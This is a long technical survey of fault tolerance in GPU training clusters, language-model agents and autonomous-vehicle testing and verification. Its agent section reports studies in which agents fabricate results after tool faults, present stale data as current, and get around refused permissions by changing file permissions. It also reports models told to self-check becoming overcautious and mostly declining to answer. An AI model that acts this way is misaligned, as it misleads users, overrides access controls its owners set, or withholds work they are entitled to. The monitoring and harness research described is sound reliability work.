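Saving often costs time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose that a checkpoint takes time *C*, that failures come on average every *M*, and that the run saves every *T*. Saving then takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the run repeats *T*/2 of work once every *M*:

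overhead = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives the approximation that John Young published in 1974:

*T* = √(2*CM*)

For *M* = 186 minutes and *C* = 1 minute, the best checkpoint interval is about 19 minutes and the overhead is about 10%. If a checkpoint takes 5 seconds, the interval falls to about 6 minutes and the overhead to 3% (illustrative figures). The formula assumes that *C* is much shorter than *M* and that failures occur at random.

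The 3% lost to saving and repeated work also leaves out the time to find the faulty machine and restart. Wan and colleagues report that restarting alone often takes more than 10 minutes on 10,000 GPUs. Ten minutes in every 186 is another 5%. Once checkpoints are quick to save, operators gain more from restarting faster than from saving more often.

### ByteDance's recovery system

ByteDance's ByteRobust system shortens both. On 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save of a model with 256 billion parameters stopped training for about 13 seconds. ByteRobust copies the data while the GPUs are computing, which cut the pause to 0.02 seconds and let it save after every step with a slowdown of less than 1%. It also keeps spare machines ready with all the software installed.

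In a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the elapsed time was spent on productive training. The remaining 3% is about 2.7 days, or more than 600,000 GPU-hours. The productive share fell slightly late in the run, when a new feature caused software failures and the machines broke down more often. It was lower in a second, month-long run that trained a different type of model.

These results come from a system designed for one machine failing at a time. Wan and colleagues assume that machines fail independently and calculate that a job on 1,024 machines needs four spares. A power failure that stops a whole hall violates this assumption, and four spares are then of no use.

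Checkpoints are similarly vulnerable to power failures. ByteRobust keeps each machine's checkpoints in its own memory and in that of another machine in the same job, so both copies are lost if both machines lose power. Copies on solid-state drives survive, but the run can't use them until the machines holding them are working again. A copy in remote storage takes longer to load but may be the only one available after a long outage. Operators who want protection from both kinds of failure therefore need frequent local copies and occasional remote ones.

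### Faults that give no error signal

Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 17% were deliberate restarts, mostly to change code or data. Another 11% were silent faults, and nine in ten of these were hung jobs. A hung job writes nothing to its logs, so a system that relies on logs may wait 30 or 60 minutes for a timeout.

ByteRobust finds the cause of a hang by comparing what each process is doing. Most healthy machines are waiting at the same point in the program, so those at a different point are suspects. The system removes the whole group of machines that the suspects belong to. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, that can mean replacing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Replacing the healthy ones too wastes far less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a more exact search.

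A GPU that returns wrong numbers is harder to find. The averaging step mixes its errors into every copy of the model, so all the machines soon have the same wrong values. Nvidia's standard diagnostic tool found only 70% of such faults at ByteDance. In one case, engineers needed more than 8 hours of tests to identify the faulty machines.

When other checks fail, ByteRobust repeats a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0, and machine 13 is faulty. The first round uses six groups of four neighbouring machines, and the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method works if only one machine is faulty and the error happens again, which it may not if the fault is intermittent.

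Operators notice such errors mainly when the results become absurd, for example when a value turns into "not a number". ByteDance counted 148 incidents of this kind, some of them caused by faulty code or data. After locating the fault, ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average to resolve them, compared with a minute and a half for the most common GPU errors. Smaller errors may never be noticed, because training tolerates some noise. Frequent checkpoints don't help, since a checkpoint saved after the error contains it too. Operators have to go back to one saved before the error, so they need to know when it began.

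### Failure rates for 100,000 GPUs

Larger clusters fail more often, but published failure rates need careful reading. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) state in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has over 3,000 interruptions a week, and give the rate as 30 per 1,000 machines. The two figures agree only if each machine has a single GPU. With the usual eight GPUs per machine, the cluster would have 12,500 machines, and a rate of 30 per 1,000 would mean 375 interruptions a week.

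Data from Llama 3's training support the lower figure. The run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about 54 a week. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 330 a week.

This difference determines whether such a run is practical. At 375 interruptions a week, one comes every 27 minutes, and a 10-minute restart after each would take up more than a third of the time, but the run would still make progress. At 3,000 a week, one comes every 3.4 minutes, so the next failure would usually arrive before the restart was complete.

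Chen and colleagues appear to make the same mistake for clusters that run finished models. They report 8.8 failures a week on 4,000 GPUs, which is 2.2 per 1,000 GPUs, not per 1,000 machines as they write. With eight GPUs per machine, the rate is 17.6 per 1,000 machines. With this correction, training fails less than twice as often as serving, not almost 14 times as often. Users of a hosted model see such failures as errors or slow answers.

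### What reinforcement learning adds

After the main training, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematical problem or repairing a program, and then a trainer adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. The attempts, called rollouts, take up about 80% of the time in reasoning tasks and may run on different machines from the trainer.

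Idle GPUs are therefore a less reliable sign of a fault than in ordinary training, since a healthy machine may be idle while it waits for a search engine or another tool to answer. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever one machine is idle would remove healthy machines. If it waits until all are idle, it could miss a failed trainer for hours while the longest rollouts finish.

RobustRL, a system by Chen and colleagues, uses different failure tests for trainers and for machines that produce rollouts. It treats a trainer as failed if its GPUs do no work for five minutes during the training phase. If a rollout machine produces no output for 60 seconds, RobustRL sends it a heartbeat request and treats it as failed only if it doesn't reply.

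A full restart also loses more work in reinforcement learning, because it discards unfinished rollouts that may have taken many minutes. RobustRL restarts only the part that failed. If a trainer machine fails, a rollout machine can take its place, so the operators don't need to keep spare machines idle.

The system saves a checkpoint after every step because a trainer that went back several steps would no longer match the model that produces the rollouts. Saving blocks the trainer for less than 5 seconds, which is a small delay when a step takes minutes or hours.

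In tests on 256 GPUs with frequent injected faults, productive time was over 80% with RobustRL and 60% with ByteRobust. Whole runs finished 8.4% to 17.4% sooner with RobustRL. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so the gain at the scale of ByteDance's runs is unknown. RobustRL still restarts the whole run if it loses a machine that manages the rollouts and their tool calls.

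## How language-model agents behave when tools and services fail

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a short plan and a tool call, such as a search for a customer's unpaid invoices. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the call to the invoice service and adds the result to the text the model uses to plan its next step. The model has no other information about the invoices, so a wrong result can affect every later step.

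Faults can enter this loop at several points, and only some of them produce an error signal.

| Fault | What happens in the invoice search | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The harness gets no answer in time, though the service may have received the call | Yes |
| Error message | The service refuses the search or reports that it is overloaded | Yes |
| Changed field name | The service has renamed the filter "status" to "state" | Only if it rejects the old name |
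| Truncated result | The service returns the first 50 of 100 invoices | Often none |
| Stale value | The service returns last week's list, which includes invoices the customer has since paid | None |

If a service ignores an outdated filter name in an agent's request for unpaid invoices, it returns paid invoices too, and the agent's total is too high. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but faulty requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a wrong result that looked normal. Some ignored a misnamed filter, which made one count 691 times too large. Others dropped a filter because of a typo in its value, or returned fewer records than requested without a warning.

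### Which faults a retry can cure

Retrying a failed request helps if something triggers the retry and the cause of the failure is temporary, as when an overloaded service times out. If each attempt is independent and succeeds half the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. When a service returns outdated data, no error message triggers a retry, and a second request usually returns the same data.

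In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) measured this difference with a tool that records every response in a normal run, then repeats the run with one response changed. They used 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and tested five agents built on four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. With automatic retries, the weakest agent, Llama, passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three, but only three stale-data scenarios instead of four.

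Retries also raised its result on refused permissions from three to ten, because AgentCheck changes only one response and the second attempt reaches a working tool. But most real refusals last until somebody changes the permission.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. It draws on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects. Of the fully classified failures, about 91% recurred until somebody fixed the cause. Around 71% produced an explicit error, so retrying would often fail even when the tool reports an error. But people seldom file a report about a single timeout, so temporary faults are probably more common in use than in these threads.

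Silent faults can also be temporary. In one test by Dip and colleagues, only the first call returned a wrong result. Sending every call twice and keeping the second answer gave 60.4% task success, compared with 47.6% for their own method. When the fault was permanent, doing this left 74.4% of answers wrong, compared with 74.0% without it. Sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

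### Errors that agents miss

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks to measure how often agents react to a fault. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool worked correctly, so some of the reports in the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

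AgentCheck found a similar gap. The five agents it tested passed an average of at least 8.6 out of 10 scenarios for each type of timeout, error or refusal, but at most 5.2 for each type of bad data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, although the tool's result included the year.

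An instruction to check each tool result made no measurable difference in Kraishan's trials, though only the two Claude versions received it. Models with extended reasoning reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts. They changed their next action more often but were no more likely to reach the right end state.

### Invented results

After a tool fails, an agent may also state a result it never obtained. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured this with 30 tasks on real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers injected nine types of fault and compared each final answer with the known correct one. The table covers 2,100 runs with faults.

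| Model | Fabricated | Reported failure or gave no result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the model did. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when they received partial data, but in 15.3% when they were refused permission, a failure they usually reported. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues changed only the content of the faulty response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the response contained partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal.

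"Fabrication" here covers two mistakes, making up a number and calculating correctly from incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up correctly but reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor in which a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step after a visible error and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main numbers appear in any tool output and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the tools returned. If the check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

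The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, it lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs no error appeared, so the monitor never acted. Checking a total against the data would not reveal the problem either, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data.

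Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, but Kraishan checked whether an agent mentioned a problem, while Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer. An agent that recognises bad data and works around it without saying so would do poorly on the first measure and well on the second.

### Checks outside the model

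A wrong count can look exactly like a right one, so the harness may need more queries to expose it. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 mouse samples, of which 30 are liver samples (illustrative figures). A search for "mouse and liver" should return 30 and a search for "mouse and not liver" should return 90. In general, for any two conditions A and B:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

If the service ignores the second filter, both searches return 120. Their sum is 240 instead of 120, which proves that something is wrong.

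Dip and colleagues ran this check on seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and compared several ways to use the result.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a silent fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warning to the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
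| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Most agents that received only a warning gave the suspect number anyway. Allowing agents to leave the question open helped much more, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the number worked for all seven models.

The drawback is that agents give fewer answers. With the harness in control, they answered correctly in only 2.4% of runs with a fault, compared with 16.4% without a check. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, guarded agents would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. Withholding an answer is better before a payment, but a researcher who wants a rough count may prefer more answers. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues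 wrote after finalizing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A simpler check did more to help agents recover. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for each of nine real databases. Without a safeguard, 89.8% of answers were wrong. They then made the harness compare each request with the database's published list of parameters and reject unknown names. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check exposes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the agent can look for the right name.

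### Larger models and reliability scores

Iannillo and colleagues tested whether a larger model handles faults better. They ran gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, three times each, under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. One condition injected faults in the proportions they had found in bug reports. A language model graded the results, and the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

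The larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one (estimated difference −0.009), but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.39 to 0.37, is so wide that either model could have a substantial advantage. The choice of framework may matter more than model size, though the evidence for that is also weak.

Some runs scored well because the agent worked without its tools. In one, it converted units from memory and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. This fallback is reasonable for arithmetic, but it would produce an invented answer if the user asked for today's share price.

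Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a general measure of how much accuracy survives a fault:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, the second figure divided by the first. Environment robustness uses the same ratio after changes such as renamed fields or new date formats, and prompt robustness uses it after the instructions are reworded. These scores measure the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps, so an agent with low accuracy still scores 1 if its accuracy does not change.

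Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. Most scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and environment changes. Scores differed more between models when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The way faults reached the agents helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found near-perfect fault scores while Iannillo and colleagues measured a 60% drop. Rabanser and colleagues selected 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to their published pseudocode, the test software then retried each of these calls up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Of 1,000 calls, 200 would get a fault, but only 21 would still fail after the retries (200 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Nine in ten of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, all of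 which are visible errors. The scores show that current agents handle an occasional visible error well, but they provide very little evidence about how agents handle lasting or silent faults.

### The strongest models

Most of the evidence on silent faults comes from small or older models. The main exception is from Dip and colleagues, who later repeated their counting test with three versions of GPT-5.6. Without a safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with a silent fault, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. Sol was the most accurate of the three when there was no fault, at 98.6%.

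Even a more capable agent cannot detect a fault from a response that contains no trace of it, so it has to make further queries. When Dip and colleagues told the three models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but correct answers on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models had apparently become so cautious that they mostly refused to answer. When the harness ran the check and withheld bad counts, at most 1.4% of answers were wrong, and accuracy on tasks without faults was 98.1%.

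These tests covered one company's models and ran on an internal platform whose logs are not public. None of the studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.6, and Claude Opus 5.5 appears only as the grader in Kaynar and colleagues' study. A newer model might check suspicious results without becoming overcautious, but no published fault test has shown this yet. Until one does, developers have good reason to put the check in the harness, where it works largely independently of the model.

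### How to recover without paying twice

Suppose an agent pays a €480 invoice. The payment service takes the money, but its confirmation gets lost and the harness reports a timeout. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that never arrived, and if it tries again, the customer pays €960.

An action is safe to retry if it is idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 °C is idempotent, but raising it by 2 °C is not. To make a payment idempotent, the harness creates a unique key before the first attempt and sends the same key with every attempt. The service stores the key with the outcome. If the key arrives again, the service returns the original confirmation without charging again.

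The key has to identify the intended payment, not the attempt or the exact wording of the request. In up to 22.2% of Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault, but they used identical arguments in fewer than 2%. Some of these calls were probably separate pieces of work, but a filter that blocks only exact copies would still let through a second payment with a slightly different reference line.

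Saving the payment's idempotency key to disk preserves it if the agent crashes. Before paying, the harness records the invoice, the key and that it is about to pay, and afterwards it records the confirmation. If it restarts and finds only the first record, it checks with the service whether the payment went through. Restoring an agent's memory doesn't reverse payments it has already sent, whereas a training run can return to an old checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. If the service supports neither idempotency keys nor status queries, the agent should stop and tell a person that the payment may or may not have gone through.

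Retries also need a system-wide limit. If the network software, the harness and the model each make up to three attempts, one failing request can turn into 27. When thousands of agents do this at once, they can keep an overloaded service from recovering, much as the requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed its staff. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and to randomize the waits so that the agents don't all retry at the same time.

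Some errors, most clearly a refused permission, call for no retry. Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of files they could not read, and DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, but AgentCheck fails an agent that works around a refusal. AgentCheck's stricter rule is better for real use, because an error message doesn't show whether somebody blocked the file by mistake or on purpose. An agent should change permissions only if its owner has authorised it to.

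When recovery fails, the agent should state in its final report which actions it completed, which failed and which have an unknown outcome. For example, if two of five payments have already gone out, it is not enough to report "I could not finish."

### Losing the hosted model

Many agents reach their model over the network, so the model can fail like any other service. The agent then can't plan its next step, even though its tools may all still work. On 10 June 2025, many requests to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's interface for developers failed for hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both in this common-cause failure.

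Hosted models can also fail silently. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. The service stayed up, so a monitor that checked only for a response would have missed the problem.

A short delay in one model call can delay the whole job by much longer. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Over 30 tasks with five runs each, the whole job took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. ChatDev's runs vary even without the delay, so some of the extra time may be chance. In a simple chain of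 two agents, the same delay added about one second.

A harness can restore service after an outage by sending requests to a substitute model, but the agent's behaviour may then change in ways that its overall success rate does not reflect. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers at similar rates, 67.6% and 62.9%, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. An operator who switched from DeepSeek to Haiku might therefore see little change in the success rate but get many more fabricated results.

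Safeguards may also lose most of their effect when a developer switches models, even within the same family. In the counting test, a plain warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Terra's only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and Luna's rose slightly. The format of tool calls can also cause problems. In Kraishan's trials, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some calls as ordinary text, so the harness never carried them out.

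None of these studies replaced the model mid-task. A substitute that takes over halfway has only the transcript and saved records, so an unclear record of a payment could lead it to pay again. Operators can test for this before an outage, using the prompts, tools and faults that the substitute will meet. They need to run each task several times, because in Kraishan's trials two fault-free runs of the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Until a substitute passes, the operator can let it read invoices and prepare payments, but hold the payments until the usual model returns or a person approves them.

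## What testing and safety cases can show

Tests that simulate outages cover only the failures that testers thought to include. Developers therefore add operating statistics, mathematical proofs and a safety case, which is a written argument that ties the evidence together. Some of these methods support much stronger claims than others, but each depends on an assumption that its own results can't confirm.

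### Scenario tests

In a scenario test, engineers specify a situation, such as a dark junction in rain with a cyclist approaching from the left. They run the vehicle through it on a track or in a simulator and check whether it breaks a safety limit. A pass shows that the vehicle handled that situation in that setting. To conclude anything about how the vehicle will behave on the road, engineers must assume that the simulator behaves like the real world and that the tested situations resemble those the vehicle will meet. Simulators can be badly wrong. For example, Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot strayed much further from its path in reality than in simulation.

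A pass rate in scenario tests doesn't give the failure rate in operation. Suppose a car passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios. It may be very safe if the ten failures involve events that happen on one trip in a million, but it may fail every day if one of them is a left turn in low sun. Engineers need to know how often each scenario occurs before they can combine the results into a failure rate, which is one reason *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for a firmer statistical basis.

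A draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes two ways to list the conditions to test. Designers can break the intended domain down into weather, lighting and road conditions, or they can start from failures in the field and identify the conditions that caused them. The draft requires testing disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful.

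The edge of the operational design domain needs its own tests, because a vehicle that doesn't notice it has left the domain won't start its fallback. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, ask engineers to check whether the system recognises the boundary too late, raises false alarms, or switches rapidly between "inside" and "outside". They warn that tests can only sample a complex boundary, such as a fog limit that depends on visibility, daylight and speed together. A simpler, stricter limit is easier to check. In one of their examples, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but its software applies a single limit of 12 km/h.

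### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. It can create situations that are rare in ordinary driving, such as a link that fails halfway through a turn. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. For a shuttle with remote assistance, a test might cut the link for 20 seconds as the shuttle enters a junction, so that no messages get through, with the expected hazard that the shuttle stops in the path of crossing traffic.

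The timing of a communication fault matters because the same fault can be harmless on an empty road. *LAST-V2X* (2026) tests cars that exchange messages with roadside units, and ties each communication fault to a traffic or signal event. It runs tests in pairs with the same controller, route, traffic and random seed, so engineers can attribute a different outcome to the fault. The simulation bases message delivery on the positions of the car and transmitter and on the surrounding streets, rather than assuming one average loss rate.

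Other tests connect real computing hardware to a simulated road. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data, imitates misaligned sensors and flips bits in processor registers, so that the errors spread through later calculations.

Fault-injection tests estimate coverage, the share of faults against which the protection works. The estimate is reliable only if the injected faults resemble real ones in type, timing and combination. Language-model agents, for example, cope much better with brief, visible errors than with silent ones, so a test limited to visible errors would overstate their coverage. A test can also miss failures if it includes too little of the system. Simulating one Waymo car at darkened traffic signals would have shown only a short wait for confirmation, because it took hundreds of cars to create the backlog of requests in San Francisco.

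### Failure-free operation

Statistics from operation support a claim about future performance, provided that the future resembles the trials. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, it completes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

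After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After three city-wide outages without a failure, the bound is 63%, because a fleet that failed in 63% of outages would still get through three in a row 5% of the time (0.37³). Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 outages without a failure, or about three centuries at one outage a year.

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits a study by the research organisation RAND of how far driverless cars must travel to support a claim of 8.72 fatal events per billion miles, 20% below the human rate in 2013. With no fatal events, 3/*n* gives about 344 million miles. RAND's figure is 4.97 billion miles, over which a fleet with exactly that rate would have about 43 fatal events. A conservative Bayesian method,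 which uses the least favourable starting belief that fits what the assessors already know, requires 10 to 20 times more miles than RAND's figure.

Even millions of kilometres without a failure provide little evidence about how a vehicle will perform in a major outage or an earthquake. Suppose, for illustration, that one kilometre in 100,000 is driven during a major outage. Ten million kilometres without a failure then include only 100 km of outage driving, so the upper bound on the failure rate during an outage is about 3 per 100 km. If the record includes no driving during an earthquake, the data put no limit on the failure rate during one.

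A large fleet doesn't solve this, because cars that run the same software in the same outage are not independent trials. If all 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had driven without a problem, treating them as independent would give a bound of 0.4%. If the correlation between any two cars' outcomes were 0.1, the usual correction for clustered data would divide 829 by 1 + 828 × 0.1, leaving the equivalent of about ten independent trials and a bound of about 26%.

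Repeated tests of one machine can also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. If these are 1% and 90%, failures come in long clusters, and the system passes 300 tests in a row 73% of the time. If failures were independent at the same overall rate, it would do so only 5% of the time. When failures may be correlated, 300 straight passes are therefore much weaker evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

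Evidence from operation is also specific to the software version in use at the time. Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals after the December blackout, so the 7,000 crossings that day are only indirect evidence about the cars now on the road.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output *f*(*x*) has a required property for every input *x* in a mathematically defined set *X*, rather than testing a sample of inputs. The engineer supplies the network *f*, the set *X* and the property. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to ISO/IEC (2023). A common property is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same correct answer for every image within a small distance *ε* of a given photograph.

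Most leading verification tools calculate a range that must contain the network's output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example in which this range is too wide to prove that a network is safe. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so simple interval arithmetic puts *z* between −4 and 4. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, which never exceeds 2. If safety requires *z* to stay below 3, interval arithmetic can't prove that it does, but a method that tracks how *y*₁ and *y*₂ depend on the inputs can.

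When the range is still too wide, a complete verifier splits the problem. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier can treat the two cases separately. With *k* such units, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations to check, so the verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

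An annual competition shows which neural networks researchers try to verify. The table lists some of the problems set, as described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Not every tool solved all of them.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one proof would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five values that describe the aircraft's state |
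| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One photograph, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 342,000 to 855,000, including an image generator | Slanted versions of one digit that the generator can produce |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved by about 0.01 mm or turned by a tiny angle |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image |

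The transformer test uses models with only two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. These models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than 700 times as large as VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition.

Memory is a practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 GB, before the verifier stores its own data. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved peak memory, but in deeper networks it made the calculated ranges far too wide. Splitting only the stored weights left the ranges unchanged and reduced memory use by 34% to 39%. They used this method to complete a proof for an image classifier from the competition, but most of the memory in such proofs holds data about individual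 units, which the method doesn't split.

### Why fog is hard to define

Even a verifier with unlimited memory would need a definition of the inputs it must check. Fog lightens distant objects more than near ones, blurs edges and scatters light from headlights. A set that allows every colour value to change by up to 100/255 might include most foggy versions of a photograph, but it would also include images in which a pedestrian has vanished. No detector could pass, so a failed proof would not show whether the detector works in fog. Some networks can be proved robust to changes of up to 1/255, but that limit is far too small to cover fog.

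Engineers can instead describe fog with a few numbers, such as density and distance, and use a simulator or a generative model to turn those numbers into images. The digit test in the table works this way. Its proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen limits, but whether it holds for real inputs depends on how realistic the generator is. For a new road layout, it is hard even to state what the car should do. A proof needs a rule that covers every possible arrangement of cones and temporary lanes, and no such rule exists.

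Proofs are most useful when the inputs are few and physical, as with the collision-avoidance network, or when the verified part is a simple fallback controller.

A proof may also describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore fix the software versions used to check counterexamples, which makes the checks repeatable but can't settle cases very close to the limit. Verifiers contain bugs too, so the competition includes problems with known answers. In one set every property is false, so any claimed proof probably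 reveals an error in the tool.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, either from the limits of the intended function, such as a camera that can't see through fog, or from foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Under the standard, makers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The dark traffic signals in San Francisco are a good example of such a hazard, since the cars' hardware was working.

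The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), surveys methods, and its second covers formal verification. ISO/IEC lists the third, on statistical methods, as a final draft awaiting approval. Under the December 2025 draft of that part, developers should set thresholds, justify them, and test each part of the domain against its own threshold. The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, handling background noise is an example of the first and handling Austrian German is an example of the second. Under the draft, developers should also repeat tests when they move a network to a chip with different arithmetic, and must check the network regularly in use.

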